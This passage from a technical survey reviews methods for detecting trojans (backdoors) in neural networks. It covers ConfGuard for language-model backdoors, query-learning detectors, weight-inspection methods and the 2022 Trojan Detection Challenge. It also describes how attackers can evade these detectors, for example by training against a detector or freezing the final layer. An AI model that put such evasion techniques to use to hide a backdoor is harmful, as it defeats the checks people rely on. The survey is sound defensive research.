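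ConfGuard flags the output and stops the model when more than ten tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99. It raised the average time per answer from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. It needs only the most likely token's probability, which some commercial providers report to their customers.

The experiments covered three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three datasets and five kinds of trigger. The triggers were rare words, a particular sentence structure, and text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. In the main tests, the attacker's sentence was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. ConfGuard caught 94.1% to 99.8% of triggered outputs, averaged over the triggers, and wrongly flagged 1.4% to 18.6% of clean ones, depending on the model and dataset.

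Those false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. On general chat data the rate was 3.8% to 6.0%, so a service that answered a million clean requests a day would cut off 38,000 to 60,000 of them. ConfGuard flagged 60% of clean answers in the worst case, which combined the Qwen model, a set of commonsense questions and a different target sentence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen these or similar questions in training. If so, the monitor correctly detected memorized text, but the text was harmless.

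ConfGuard also depends on the trojan producing a fixed sentence, as it did in all these tests. A target of ten tokens or fewer can't push the count past ten by itself. A trojan that makes a model write insecure code, worded differently each time, may not produce a long run of near-certain tokens. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) likewise consider the method impractical when one trigger has several possible outputs. Detection was also weaker on the commonsense questions when the attacker had poisoned only a small share of the training data, presumably because the model had memorized the sentence less firmly.

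Excessive confidence is the symptom in this section that most resembles sshd's use of processor time. It is a by-product of how the attacker installed the trojan, and a monitor can detect it without understanding what the output would do. Unlike the delay in sshd, it appears only once the model starts writing the attacker's sentence. Stopping the model at the eleventh token may be early enough to prevent a command from running.

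### Learning which queries to send

Queries that produce different outputs from clean and trojaned networks are hard to guess, so two methods from 2019 learn them from a set of networks labelled clean or trojaned.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). The defender trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned networks for the same task as the suspect network. Each trojaned network gets a random trigger, target label and share of poisoned data, so the collection covers many possible attacks. The defender then creates ten queries, which start out as random noise, and sends them to every network. For a task with ten classes, each network's outputs form a list of 100 probabilities. A small second network, the meta-classifier, takes this list as input and estimates whether a trojan is present.

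Training uses gradients to adjust the meta-classifier and the queries together, so that the answers of clean and trojaned networks become easier to tell apart. This requires the weights of the defender's own networks but not those of the suspect, which only has to answer the ten finished queries. (For text, the queries have to enter as embeddings, so ordinary access through a provider's interface is not enough.)

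Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, usually with 256 trojaned and 256 clean networks per test. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to nearly 1.00 and averaged 0.97. MNTD also detected trojans unlike those in its training collection. When the trigger relabelled every class as the next, MNTD's AUROC was at least 0.986, while Neural Cleanse scored about 0.52. STRIP scored 0.63 on digits and no better than chance on CIFAR-10, although the researchers had to adapt it to judge whole networks, which it was not designed to do.

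*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) independently developed much the same idea. It feeds learned images, called litmus patterns, through the network and uses a simple classifier on the output scores. The researchers trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for most tasks, about half of them trojaned, and used different triggers for training and testing the detector. Each trojan worked on only one class of image, a kind of trojan that STRIP fails to detect.

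They also ran a control directly relevant to whether trojans change behavior when the trigger is absent. They replaced the learned patterns with random noise and trained the same kind of classifier on the networks' responses. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Task | One noise image | Ten noise images | Ten learned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
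| Traffic signs, first architecture | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, second architecture | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Photographs (Tiny-ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In the digit classifiers, the trojan changed the response even to noise. But these networks had trained on one poisoned image for every two clean ones, and when the researchers reduced the ratio to one in a hundred, the detection score for noise queries fell to almost 0.6. On the harder tasks, noise queries did little better than guessing. Most of these trojans therefore had no obvious effect on the network's general behavior, and detecting them required specially designed queries.

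Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each learned pattern becomes a collection of many possible triggers, so a network that has learned to treat one small patch as decisive will respond to a fragment that resembles it. If they are right, the trojan's imprecision is the counterpart of sshd's delay, because the trojan also reacts to patterns the attacker never chose. Neural Cleanse's reconstructions support this explanation, since they activated trojans without matching the true trigger. The queries would then work only for triggers that resemble those in the training collection. Some evidence supports this. On traffic-sign networks, patterns learned from 7 × 7 pixel triggers scored 0.83 against 5 × 5 triggers, and patterns learned from 5 × 5 triggers scored 0.80 against 7 × 7 triggers. MNTD's success with unfamiliar attacks suggests that the limit is not strict.

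### The cost of a population, and an attacker who knows the queries

Once the queries exist, testing a network takes milliseconds. Kolouri and colleagues needed about 20 milliseconds for a traffic-sign network, compared with 30 minutes for their simplified version of Neural Cleanse. Nearly all the computing time goes into training the population of networks. Each digit network took 12 seconds to train, so MNTD's 4,096 networks took about 14 hours. If each network took a week, 4,096 would take 79 years on the same hardware. Xu and colleagues also got good results with smaller collections, but even 256 networks would take almost five years at a week each.

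Each network took little computation because the networks were small and often inaccurate. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that MNTD tested were right about 61% of the time, and the defender's own classifiers, trained on much less data, were right only 39% of the time. MNTD also performed worse when its collection did not include the suspect network's architecture. In that case, its AUROC on networks that distinguish dogs from cats was between 0.81 and 0.90.

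Both methods fail against an attacker who has the queries and the classifier. The attacker adds the detector's score to the training loss and trains the trojaned network until the detector classifies it as clean. This always worked in Xu and colleagues' experiments, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success.

Their remedy is to keep part of the detector secret. For each new batch of networks, the defender gives the meta-classifier new random weights, leaves them fixed and learns only the queries. An attacker who knows the procedure but not the weights can only train against a substitute detector. Under this attack, the AUROC averaged 0.89 and fell to 0.76 in the worst case. The attacker in this test trained against a single substitute, and one who trained against many might do better. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 tested MNTD against trojans designed to be hard to detect.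 Mathematicians have since constructed trojans that no practical number of queries can reveal.

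## Reading the weights of classifiers

When an attacker plants a trojan by data poisoning, the trojan exists only in the weights, so the trojaned network must differ from the clean network that the same training would have produced without the poisoned images. But the defender does not have that clean network, and two clean networks that start from different random weights also differ in almost every weight. Weight inspection can work only if trojans change the weights in a recognizable way.

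### An outlier in the final layer

In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues predicted such a change from how training adjusts a classifier's final layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, z. The final layer has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each feature by the matching weight in that class's row and adds the products. In most image classifiers, no feature is negative because the step before the final layer replaces negative values with zero.

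During training, each image changes the row for class i as follows:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) z

Here η is the step size, yᵢ is 1 if the image has label i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the probability the network currently gives to class i. Suppose a stop sign has the features (2, 0, 1), η is 0.1, and the network gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.1. The clean image changes the speed-limit row by 0.1 × (0 − 0.1) × (2, 0, 1), or (−0.02, 0, −0.01). If the attacker puts a sticker on the sign and labels the image "speed limit", the change is (0.18, 0, 0.09), ignoring any features the sticker adds.

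In a clean network, each label's row of weights gains weight only from images of its own class. In a trojaned network, the target label's row also gains weight from poisoned images of all the other classes, and these images keep most of their original features. Since no feature is negative, these gains raise the row's average weight.

To find a row that stands out, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. They average the weights in each row and compute

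Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

If the largest average is 0.010, the second largest −0.010 and the smallest −0.020, Q is 0.020 / 0.030, or 0.67. For a network with eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence. The test takes a fraction of a millisecond and needs no images. It also needs no other networks, because it compares the classes of one network with each other.

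Fields and colleagues tested it on 174 trojaned and 502 clean image classifiers from the TrojAI program. For triggers that were small colored polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. For photo-filter triggers, they write that a threshold of 0.3 missed 2% with 9% false alarms, but their table of results lists 16.3% missed at that false-alarm rate. According to the same table, missing fewer than 5% would require flagging 44.6% of the clean networks.

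The test separated 40 trojaned traffic-sign networks from 20 clean ones without error. It also identified the target label in face-recognition networks with Trojan Attack triggers, but it failed on an age classifier trojaned by the same attack. The attack had raised the average of the target label's row there too, but that average had started unusually low and was still not the highest.

### A wider retest, and how to hide the outlier

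The Q test did worse in a much broader evaluation. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, ran it on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean image classifiers spanning a dozen architectures. Even with the best threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset, the Q test detected only 64.1% of the trojaned networks and flagged 11.4% of the clean ones. Results depended heavily on the architecture. In one set of CIFAR-10 networks with patch triggers, it detected all 32 trojaned GoogLeNet networks and none of the 32 trojaned PreAct-ResNet-18 networks.

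Yu and colleagues explain this by noting that a network can favor the target label in several ways. The final layer also adds a constant, the bias, to each class's score. Some trojaned networks had ordinary weights but a high bias for the target label. In others, only part of the target label's row of weights had changed, which altered the spread of those weights more than their average.

DFBScanner computes 62 indicators for each class, including the mean, variance and size of its weights, its bias, and the angle between its row of weights and those of the other classes. It uses a selection of these indicators to score each class, and flags the network if the scores form a different pattern from those of clean networks. The class with the highest score is the suspected target. DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond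 per network. On the same networks, Neural Cleanse detected 45.3% of the trojaned ones and wrongly flagged 13.8% of the clean ones.

Achieving this accuracy required a set of labelled networks. Yu and colleagues chose the indicators and thresholds using 160 clean networks and 864 trojaned with the same types of attack as the test networks. When they left out a random half of the attacks at this stage, DFBScanner still found 88% of the trojans in CIFAR-10 networks and at least 96% in the other tasks, so it could also detect attacks that had not been used to tune it.

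An adaptive attacker can hide the change that a trojan makes to the final layer. Fields and colleagues penalized the gap between the target row's average and the others during training, which made the outlier disappear. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the ASR from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty also pushed many weights in the target row to nearly the same small negative value, which is easy to see on a plot. In a simpler attack, which worked best against DFBScanner, the attacker trains a clean network, freezes its final layer and plants the trojan in the earlier layers. DFBScanner then found only 11.7% of the trojaned CIFAR-10 networks and 2.5% of the traffic-sign networks. The ASR fell by 8 to 9 percentage points and accuracy by 2 to 3, which an attacker might well accept.

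The pattern may also be limited to image classifiers. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) did not find it in the final layers of nine trojaned networks that classify source code, for instance as defective or not.

### Statistics of whole layers

A defender can summarize the weights of every layer, rather than rely on the final one, and train a classifier on the summaries. Reese and colleagues describe several TrojAI teams that computed, for each layer, the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the weights, measures of the overall size of the weight matrix, and its singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of several perpendicular directions, and a trojan that makes a layer respond strongly to one pattern might add an unusually large one. The teams fed these numbers to standard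 classifiers, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

Checking for larger weights, which requires no trained classifier, failed to detect trojans in networks from TrojAI's image round of September 2022. The check is based on the idea that a trojaned network might need larger weights to react strongly to a small trigger. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, measured each tensor (an array of weights, such as all the filters in one layer) by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The average norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that classifying networks by them gave an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

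A random forest given the norm of each tensor separately reached 0.64. The norms therefore contain some information about trojans, but in a combination nobody had predicted, and Huster and colleagues say they have no strong explanation for why these features work. Most weight readers need a labelled population because researchers do not know in advance what to look for.

A defender can avoid some of this work by training only clean networks. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) proposes fitting a statistical model to the weights of clean networks and flagging any network whose weights are improbable under that model. The defender needs no examples of trojans, but still needs a clean dataset for the suspect network's task and enough computing power to train many networks on it.

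### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues went on to use the weights themselves instead of summaries. They treat each weight as a coordinate, so that a network with 10 million weights is a point in a space with 10 million dimensions, and ask whether a flat surface can separate the clean points from the trojaned ones. The procedure requires labelled networks of the same architecture as the suspect:

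1. **Subtract the reference model.** If all the networks descend from one public network, subtract its weights from theirs.
2. **Normalize.** Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its values.
3. **Select tensors.** Train a classifier on each tensor alone, test it on labelled networks held back from training, and keep the 25 tensors that do best.
4. **Select weights.** Within those tensors, use the value of each weight as a score and calculate its AUROC over the labelled networks. Keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is farthest from 0.5. A weight with an AUROC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because it is consistently lower in trojaned networks.
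5. **Fit a logistic regression.** This finds a coefficient aₖ for each selected weight xₖ, and a constant b, so that the formula below gives high values for trojaned networks and low values for clean ones.

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + a₁x₁ + … + a₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀))

To test a suspect network, the defender prepares its weights in the same way and puts the 1,000 selected values into the formula, which gives p, the estimated probability that the network is trojaned.

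Subtracting the reference model's weights shifts every model's weights by the same amount, so by itself it cannot make clean and trojaned models easier to separate. It helps when each tensor is then divided by its standard deviation. After the subtraction, the standard deviation measures how far fine-tuning moved the tensor, so dividing by it puts large and small movements on the same scale.

The third step keeps small tensors from being overlooked. Huster and colleagues give the example of a language model with 64 weights in a normalization layer and 20 million in the table that converts tokens to numbers. The 64 weights may be more informative, but the larger tensor offers far more opportunities for coincidence. With ten clean and ten trojaned networks, a weight unrelated to the trojan has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If the 20 million weights varied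 independently, about 200 of them would do so by chance.

### The same network in a different order

The weight at a given position often has different roles in different networks, because the hidden units of a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes. Comparing weights one by one assumes that each position has the same role in every network.

A layer with two units, A and B, receives two inputs. A has the weights (3, −1) and B has (1, 2). Each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. The output is 4A − 2B. For the inputs (2, 1), A is 5, B is 4 and the output is 12. Listing B first changes the layer's weights, read in order, from (3, −1, 1, 2) to (1, 2, 3, −1), and the output weights from (4, −2) to (−2, 4). The output stays the same for these and all other inputs.

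Training from random weights is equally likely to produce either order of the two units. If a trojan raises the weight of 3 to 5, the first position contains 5 or 1 in trojaned networks and 3 or 1 in clean ones, depending on the order, so it is a poor indicator of a trojan. Ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and real layers often have hundreds of units. An attacker can also shuffle the units of a trained network without reducing its accuracy.

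Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the values in each tensor from smallest to largest. In the example, both clean versions become (−1, 1, 2, 3) and both trojaned versions become (−1, 1, 2, 5), so the trojan always appears in the last position. But sorting discards the information about which weight connects to what. If A had the weights (3, 2) and B had (1, −1), the sorted list would be the same as for the clean layer, but the output for the input (2, 1) would be 30 instead of 12.

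The table gives the detector's AUROC with and without sorting on two collections of networks. The networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had started from random weights, and those from the TrojAI image round had started from public pretrained networks.

| Networks | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge, digits (MNIST) | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, photographs (CIFAR-10) | Random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
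| 2022 challenge, photographs (CIFAR-100) | Random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2022 challenge, traffic signs (GTSRB) | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI images, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI images, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI images, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting turned a weak or useless detector into a good one on three of the four challenge tasks. On the fourth, CIFAR-100, the unsorted detector was already perfect. Sorting lowered the score for the pretrained networks, presumably because fine-tuning leaves the units in their original order, so their positions still carry information. The size of that drop is uncertain because the sorted version scored 0.99 on the same round when it was tested on the program's own server.

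Statistics such as the mean and the singular values do not depend on the order of the units, which is one reason the TrojAI teams used them. A sorted tensor likewise describes how the values are distributed but not where they are, though in much more detail. One TrojAI team tried to keep the positions as well, with a classifier built to give the same answer for every order of the units. On small networks that detect malicious PDF files, it reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version that used histograms of the weights. However, the calculation for ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

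### How many networks, and which triggers

Linear weight classification generally needed about 50 labelled networks of the suspect's architecture. That is far fewer than the 4,096 used by the query-based method MNTD, but even 50 can be hard to obtain. A TrojAI round on language tasks supplied 210 training networks across nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each, and many of the nine detectors did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the round's published test networks, bringing the total to roughly 93 per combination, every detector scored at least 0.6 and the average was 0.77, still well below the results for images.

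The defender also has to build the population without knowing the attacker's trigger. To test how much this matters, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks from random weights on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They used two kinds of trigger, a checkerboard that changes few pixels and a faint watermark. Both had an ASR of 100% and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. The researchers then trained the detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other, using different clean networks for training and testing.

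| Architecture | Training trigger | Test trigger | Unsorted AUROC | Sorted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorting, the detector recognized trojans whose triggers were absent from its training data. This is an advantage over trigger reconstruction, which fails when the search formula cannot represent the trigger. But the experiment changed only the trigger, keeping the same dataset, architectures and people who trained the networks. The method failed on a TrojAI round in which the training and test networks differed more widely.

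### Does spare capacity hide a trojan?

On question answering, the hardest language task, Huster and colleagues' detector did better on the smaller architectures, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. They link this to an explanation that Reese and colleagues give in detail. A network barely large enough for its task needs nearly all its weights, so a trojan has to change important weights noticeably. When a network is much larger than its task requires, many of its weights hardly affect its accuracy, and training can spread the trojan over these in changes too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

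The TrojAI report describes an experiment in which detection became less accurate as the networks grew, while the dataset and trigger type stayed the same. The report advises caution because larger networks also yield more features, and a classifier with more features needs more labelled networks to learn from. Part of the decline may therefore reflect too little training data for the detector. The comparison also mixed different architectures.

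*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows theoretically that spare capacity lets a classifier hold a trojan. It studies classifiers whose inputs have more dimensions than the clean data use. In a minimal case, every clean input has the form (x₁, 0), and the classifier chooses a class by the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Clean data don't constrain w₂. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 10, the classifier handles clean inputs correctly, but changing the second number of the input (−3, 0) from 0 to 1 raises its score from −3 to 7 and so changes its class. Manoj and Blum prove that when there are enough unused dimensions, even a random direction will probably serve as a trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports a similar effect in real networks, where clean images left the trojan's neurons inactive.

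These results explain why a trojan can coexist with normal accuracy, but they don't show that it is hard to see in the weights. In the minimal case, anyone who compared w₂ across several classifiers trained on the same task would immediately notice the value of 10.

Yu and colleagues found nearly the opposite of what the explanation predicts. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner detected every trojan in the large ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet networks but only 66% of those in a small six-layer network. They suggest that a small network has to change its features broadly to fit the trojan in, whereas a large one can do it with a local change to the final layer. Size alone does not explain their results, since detection was also weaker, at 80%, in the large VGG-16. The two findings can both be true if capacity affects where the trojan's changes occur, because the TrojAI teams examined all layers and DFBScanner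 examines only the final one. Spare capacity is therefore a plausible explanation, but it still needs to be tested in isolation, for example by varying only the width of a single architecture and training enough labelled networks at each width.

Huster and colleagues still suggest on this basis that owners could avoid networks much larger than their tasks require, so that any trojan would stand out more.

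### What to do with a flagged network

Linear weight classification gives the defender only a probability that the network is trojaned. It does not identify the trigger, the target label or the images at risk. The Q test and DFBScanner identify a suspected target label but provide no information about the trigger.

A trained detector may rely on a difference that is not part of the trojan. If the trojaned networks in the labelled population were trained for slightly longer than the clean ones, or on slightly more images, a classifier could learn to recognize that instead and still score well on networks from the same source. Reese and colleagues also warn that ordinary compression, such as removing weights or storing them with fewer digits, can change a clean network's weights in ways that resemble a trojan.

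They propose using weight inspection as a first screen and trigger reconstruction to confirm its findings. This is attractive because weight inspection is much faster. In tests by Yu and colleagues, DFBScanner took about a millisecond for a network with 200 classes, while Neural Cleanse would have needed more than a day to search all of them. A reconstructed trigger would also give the defender something to test on real images. If the search finds no trigger, however, the defender still cannot tell whether the first screen raised a false alarm or the network has a trigger that the search cannot represent.

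## The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Detector developers ran most of the tests described so far and often planted the trojans themselves. In 2022, a competition at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, had different people plant and detect the trojans. Mazeika and colleagues trained thousands of clean and trojaned networks, kept the answers secret and invited anyone to find the trojans. They made the trojans hard to detect because they wanted to know whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The contest ran from July to November with a $50,000 prize fund from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and 70 teams submitted entries.

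### The networks and the rules

For the detection track, the organizers trained 3,000 image classifiers on four datasets: the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, and the German traffic signs (GTSRB). They used small convolutional networks for the digits, larger ones for the photographs and vision transformers for the signs. Half of the networks were trojaned. The organizers divided the networks equally into a training set, a validation set for practice and a test set that decided the ranking. According to the challenge's *Tracks* page, they withheld the labels of the validation and test networks. So for each dataset, teams had 250 labelled networks to learn from, half of them trojaned.

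Half of the trojans used a patch as their trigger, a rectangle of random black and white pixels whose size and position varied between networks. The others used a pattern of random noise blended into the whole image. Each trigger made its network assign a single target label to images of all classes.

The organizers made these trojans harder to find than ordinary ones by fine-tuning them into already trained clean networks, with penalties that kept the result similar to a clean network. They also trained each trojaned network to behave normally on any trigger but its own, which is a problem for methods that rely on a trojan responding to other triggers too, as learned queries may do.

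The Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* allowed teams to use as many clean images as they liked, but they could submit only five sets of predictions for the test networks. The rules on the challenge's website (2022) also barred them from training extra networks, which would have favored teams with more computing power.

Clean and trojaned networks from the same source can differ in ways unrelated to the trojan, and a participant found such a difference within days of the competition's start. In a post on the competition's forum, *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, Mantas Mazeika (mmazeika, 2022) announced that the organizers would replace the validation networks and ban such loopholes. One of his examples was a counter, which some networks store, of the batches of data they have trained on. Teams could still use anything they computed from the trained weights.

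### Five tracks

In the detection track, teams scored how likely each test network was to be trojaned, and the organizers ranked the entries by AUROC. In two other tracks, every network was trojaned. Teams predicted the trojan's target label in one and the position and shape of its trigger patch in the other, called trigger synthesis. In the evasive trojans track, teams planted trojans themselves and tried to make them hard to detect. The final round tested detectors on trojans planted with one of the best methods from the evasive trojans track.

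The organizers ran three published detectors for comparison. Neural Cleanse and ABS search for a trigger, and MNTD learns a set of queries from labelled networks. The table gives results for the four tracks in which teams analyzed networks. All figures are percentages, so an AUROC of 50 is chance level.

| Track | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 99.98 (Exness) | 73.7 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
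| Target label | Accuracy | 98.6 (HRI) | 55.7 | 28.6 | 41.6 |
| Trigger synthesis | Overlap with the true patch | 28.4 (HRI) | 6.6 | 5.5 | Not run |
| Final round | AUROC | 100 (Di Tang and IUB) | 60.3 | 49.8 | 49.0 |

The detection test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which gives 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The Exness entry's AUROC of 99.98 means that it ranked about 50 of those pairs incorrectly, while Neural Cleanse ranked about 66,000 incorrectly. QCRI came second with 99.96 and HRI third with 99.5, so high scores were not limited to one entry.

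The published detectors predicted target labels well above chance, although their scores look low. The four datasets have 10, 10, 100 and 43 classes, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Even MNTD, which the organizers had to modify for this task, was right almost five times as often.

The trigger synthesis track measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true patch divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, if the true patch is a square of 6 × 6 pixels and the prediction is the same square shifted two pixels right and two down, the squares share 16 pixels and together cover 56. The IoU is then 28.6%, about the same as the winner's average. The winning method's predictions overlapped the true patch most of the time, but a defender could not have relied on them to show what the trigger looked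 like.

IoU is a strict measure because a patch in the wrong place can still set off a trojan, as some of Neural Cleanse's reconstructions did. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can accidentally create several working triggers, in which case nobody could expect a perfect score. They argue that this matters less in the challenge because they trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers. Teams could tell with near certainty that a network was trojaned and could usually name the target label, but they seldom located the trigger precisely.

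### How the winners worked

The Exness team, three employees of a trading company, reduced each layer's weights to a few summary statistics. They combined the statistics from all the layers into one list and fitted simple regressors, which are formulas that turn such a list into a score. If a network has ten arrays of weights and the team computes four statistics per array, the regressor takes 40 numbers as input instead of hundreds of thousands or millions of weights, which makes it much easier to fit using 250 examples.

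IUB, one of the two teams with a perfect score in the final round, ran a deep time-series classifier, a neural network normally used for sequences such as sensor readings, over the weights themselves. Mazeika and colleagues found the success of both methods surprising because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels. They take it as a sign that attackers may find it hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights, which they call "good news for defenders".

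Exness probably used more than weight statistics to reach its score of 99.98. Mazeika and colleagues report that the statistics worked well on the digits and both sets of photographs, but they do not mention the traffic-sign transformers there. They also report that Exness and HRI used trigger reconstruction as part of their approach. In Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), team member Pavel Pleskov describes three solutions to the main task. The first put the team ahead on the leaderboard, and it developed the other two when competitors began to catch up. Most winning teams used different methods for different datasets and architectures.

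Reading weights also took little compute. The Exness team ran all its experiments on one computer that Pleskov had built himself. Training the labelled networks took more compute, but the organizers had already done that.

### Trojans planted to evade detection

Each entry in the evasion track consisted of 200 trojaned digit classifiers. The organizers specified the trigger and target label for each one and required an average attack success rate of at least 97%. They then used three detectors to try to distinguish these classifiers from clean ones. The first was MNTD, which they trained on the submitted networks. The second used each network's accuracy, and the third stamped random triggers on images and checked whether the predictions favored one label. An entry's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, so lower scores were better.

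| Trojans | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard trojans | 94.1 |
| The organizers' own evasive trojans | 73.9 |
| HRI | 54.2 |
| NJUST | 52.6 |
| Di Tang | 49.3 |

These scores make the winning trojans look harder to detect than they were. If a detector has an AUROC of 30, a defender can reverse its scores and get 70. The organizers had not foreseen that teams could score better by pushing the accuracy and random-trigger detectors below 50, and they admit that reversing those two detectors would have found the submitted trojans at better than chance. They report that all the winning methods were still more evasive than their own after allowing for this.

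The MNTD result does not have this flaw. Its AUROC fell to about 50, even though MNTD was trained on trojans from the same entry. Xu and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can evade MNTD by training against a detector that has already been trained, but here MNTD was trained after the attacker had finished. Mazeika and colleagues believe nobody had completely evaded it under these conditions before. However, MNTD had little training data, because five-fold cross-validation on the 200 submitted networks left only 160 trojaned networks for training at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues had used 2,048.

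For the final round, the organizers used NJUST's method to plant trojans in 500 digit classifiers and mixed them with 500 clean ones. They supplied no new labelled networks. In *Final Round Dataset*, mmazeika (2022) explains that the organizers wanted to test how well teams' existing detectors coped with a change in the networks. MNTD and ABS did no better than guessing, but Di Tang and IUB separated the two groups perfectly and Exness scored 99.7. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors does not strongly assure that a trojan will evade new ones.

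The perfect scores are impressive because the teams had never seen labelled examples of NJUST's trojans. However, they received all 1,000 test networks at once and were allowed to look for patterns across them. When Pleskov asked about this in August (pavel.pleskov, 2022, *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?*), the organizers confirmed that teams could sort unlabelled networks into clusters or add their own guesses to the training data. If the networks form two distinct clusters, a team only has to decide which cluster is trojaned, but someone who has downloaded a single suspect network can't use this method.

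### Weight readers against the lesson from software

The challenge results favor weight inspection for networks, whereas experience with software favors watching behavior over reading code. The first-place team in detection and one of the two in the final round read the weights, while three well-known behavioral detectors did poorly. But the teams that read weights had labelled examples, which code reviewers rarely have. The equivalent for XZ Utils would have been 125 releases known to contain a similar backdoor and 125 known to be clean, all from the same project. Fewer examples might have been enough, since the linear classifier that Huster and colleagues later tested on these networks generally needed about 50, but the examples must still resemble the network being tested. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, needs no labelled networks.

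Labelled examples do not explain the whole difference, because MNTD is also trained on them and scored only 63.4. MNTD judges a network by its outputs, so its low score suggests that the weights contained information about the trojan that its queries did not reveal. However, the test favored detectors that read the weights. The organizers had designed the trojans to be hard to detect and had confirmed this with MNTD, Neural Cleanse and other detectors that run the network. In the evasion track, too, teams had to fool three detectors that run the network and none that reads the weights. The weight readers in the final round were therefore tested on trojans that nobody had optimized to evade them. Later experiments on other weight readers, including DFBScanner, showed that an attacker who does optimize against them can often evade them.

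The published detectors' results are also weak evidence about behavioral testing in general. *Primary Round Concluded* (mmazeika, 2022) discloses that the organizers had written their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the competition's networks, and that they had not yet asked the original developers to check the results. The teams, by contrast, had spent months tuning their methods on the competition's data. Trigger reconstruction improved greatly with similar tuning. The PurdueRutgers team combined techniques from two search methods, K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, and identified 96.2% of target labels, compared with 55.7% for Neural Cleanse. Identifying target labels is easier than detection in one respect, because the team knew that every network was trojaned.

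Newer behavioral detectors have done better as well. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* presents TRODO, which runs the suspect network on images unlike those it was trained to classify. On trojans with a single target label, TRODO classified 90.7% of networks correctly, averaged over the challenge's four datasets and a set of faces, compared with 55.0% for Neural Cleanse, 58.1% for MNTD and 63.1% for ABS. TRODO's developers ran this test themselves on different networks, so its score is not directly comparable with those of the challenge winners, but it shows that running a network can reveal more than the older detectors found.

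What the weight readers detected is also uncertain. The organizers planted their trojans by training finished clean networks further. Unless the contest's clean networks were also trained further, a detector could have scored well by recognizing the extra training instead of the trojan. The rules banned reading the batch counter, the most obvious clue to extra training, but they let teams use every feature of the weights, which further training can also change. Researchers could find out by giving clean networks the same further training without a trigger and checking whether the weight readers flag them.

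## The TrojAI program, 2019 to 2026

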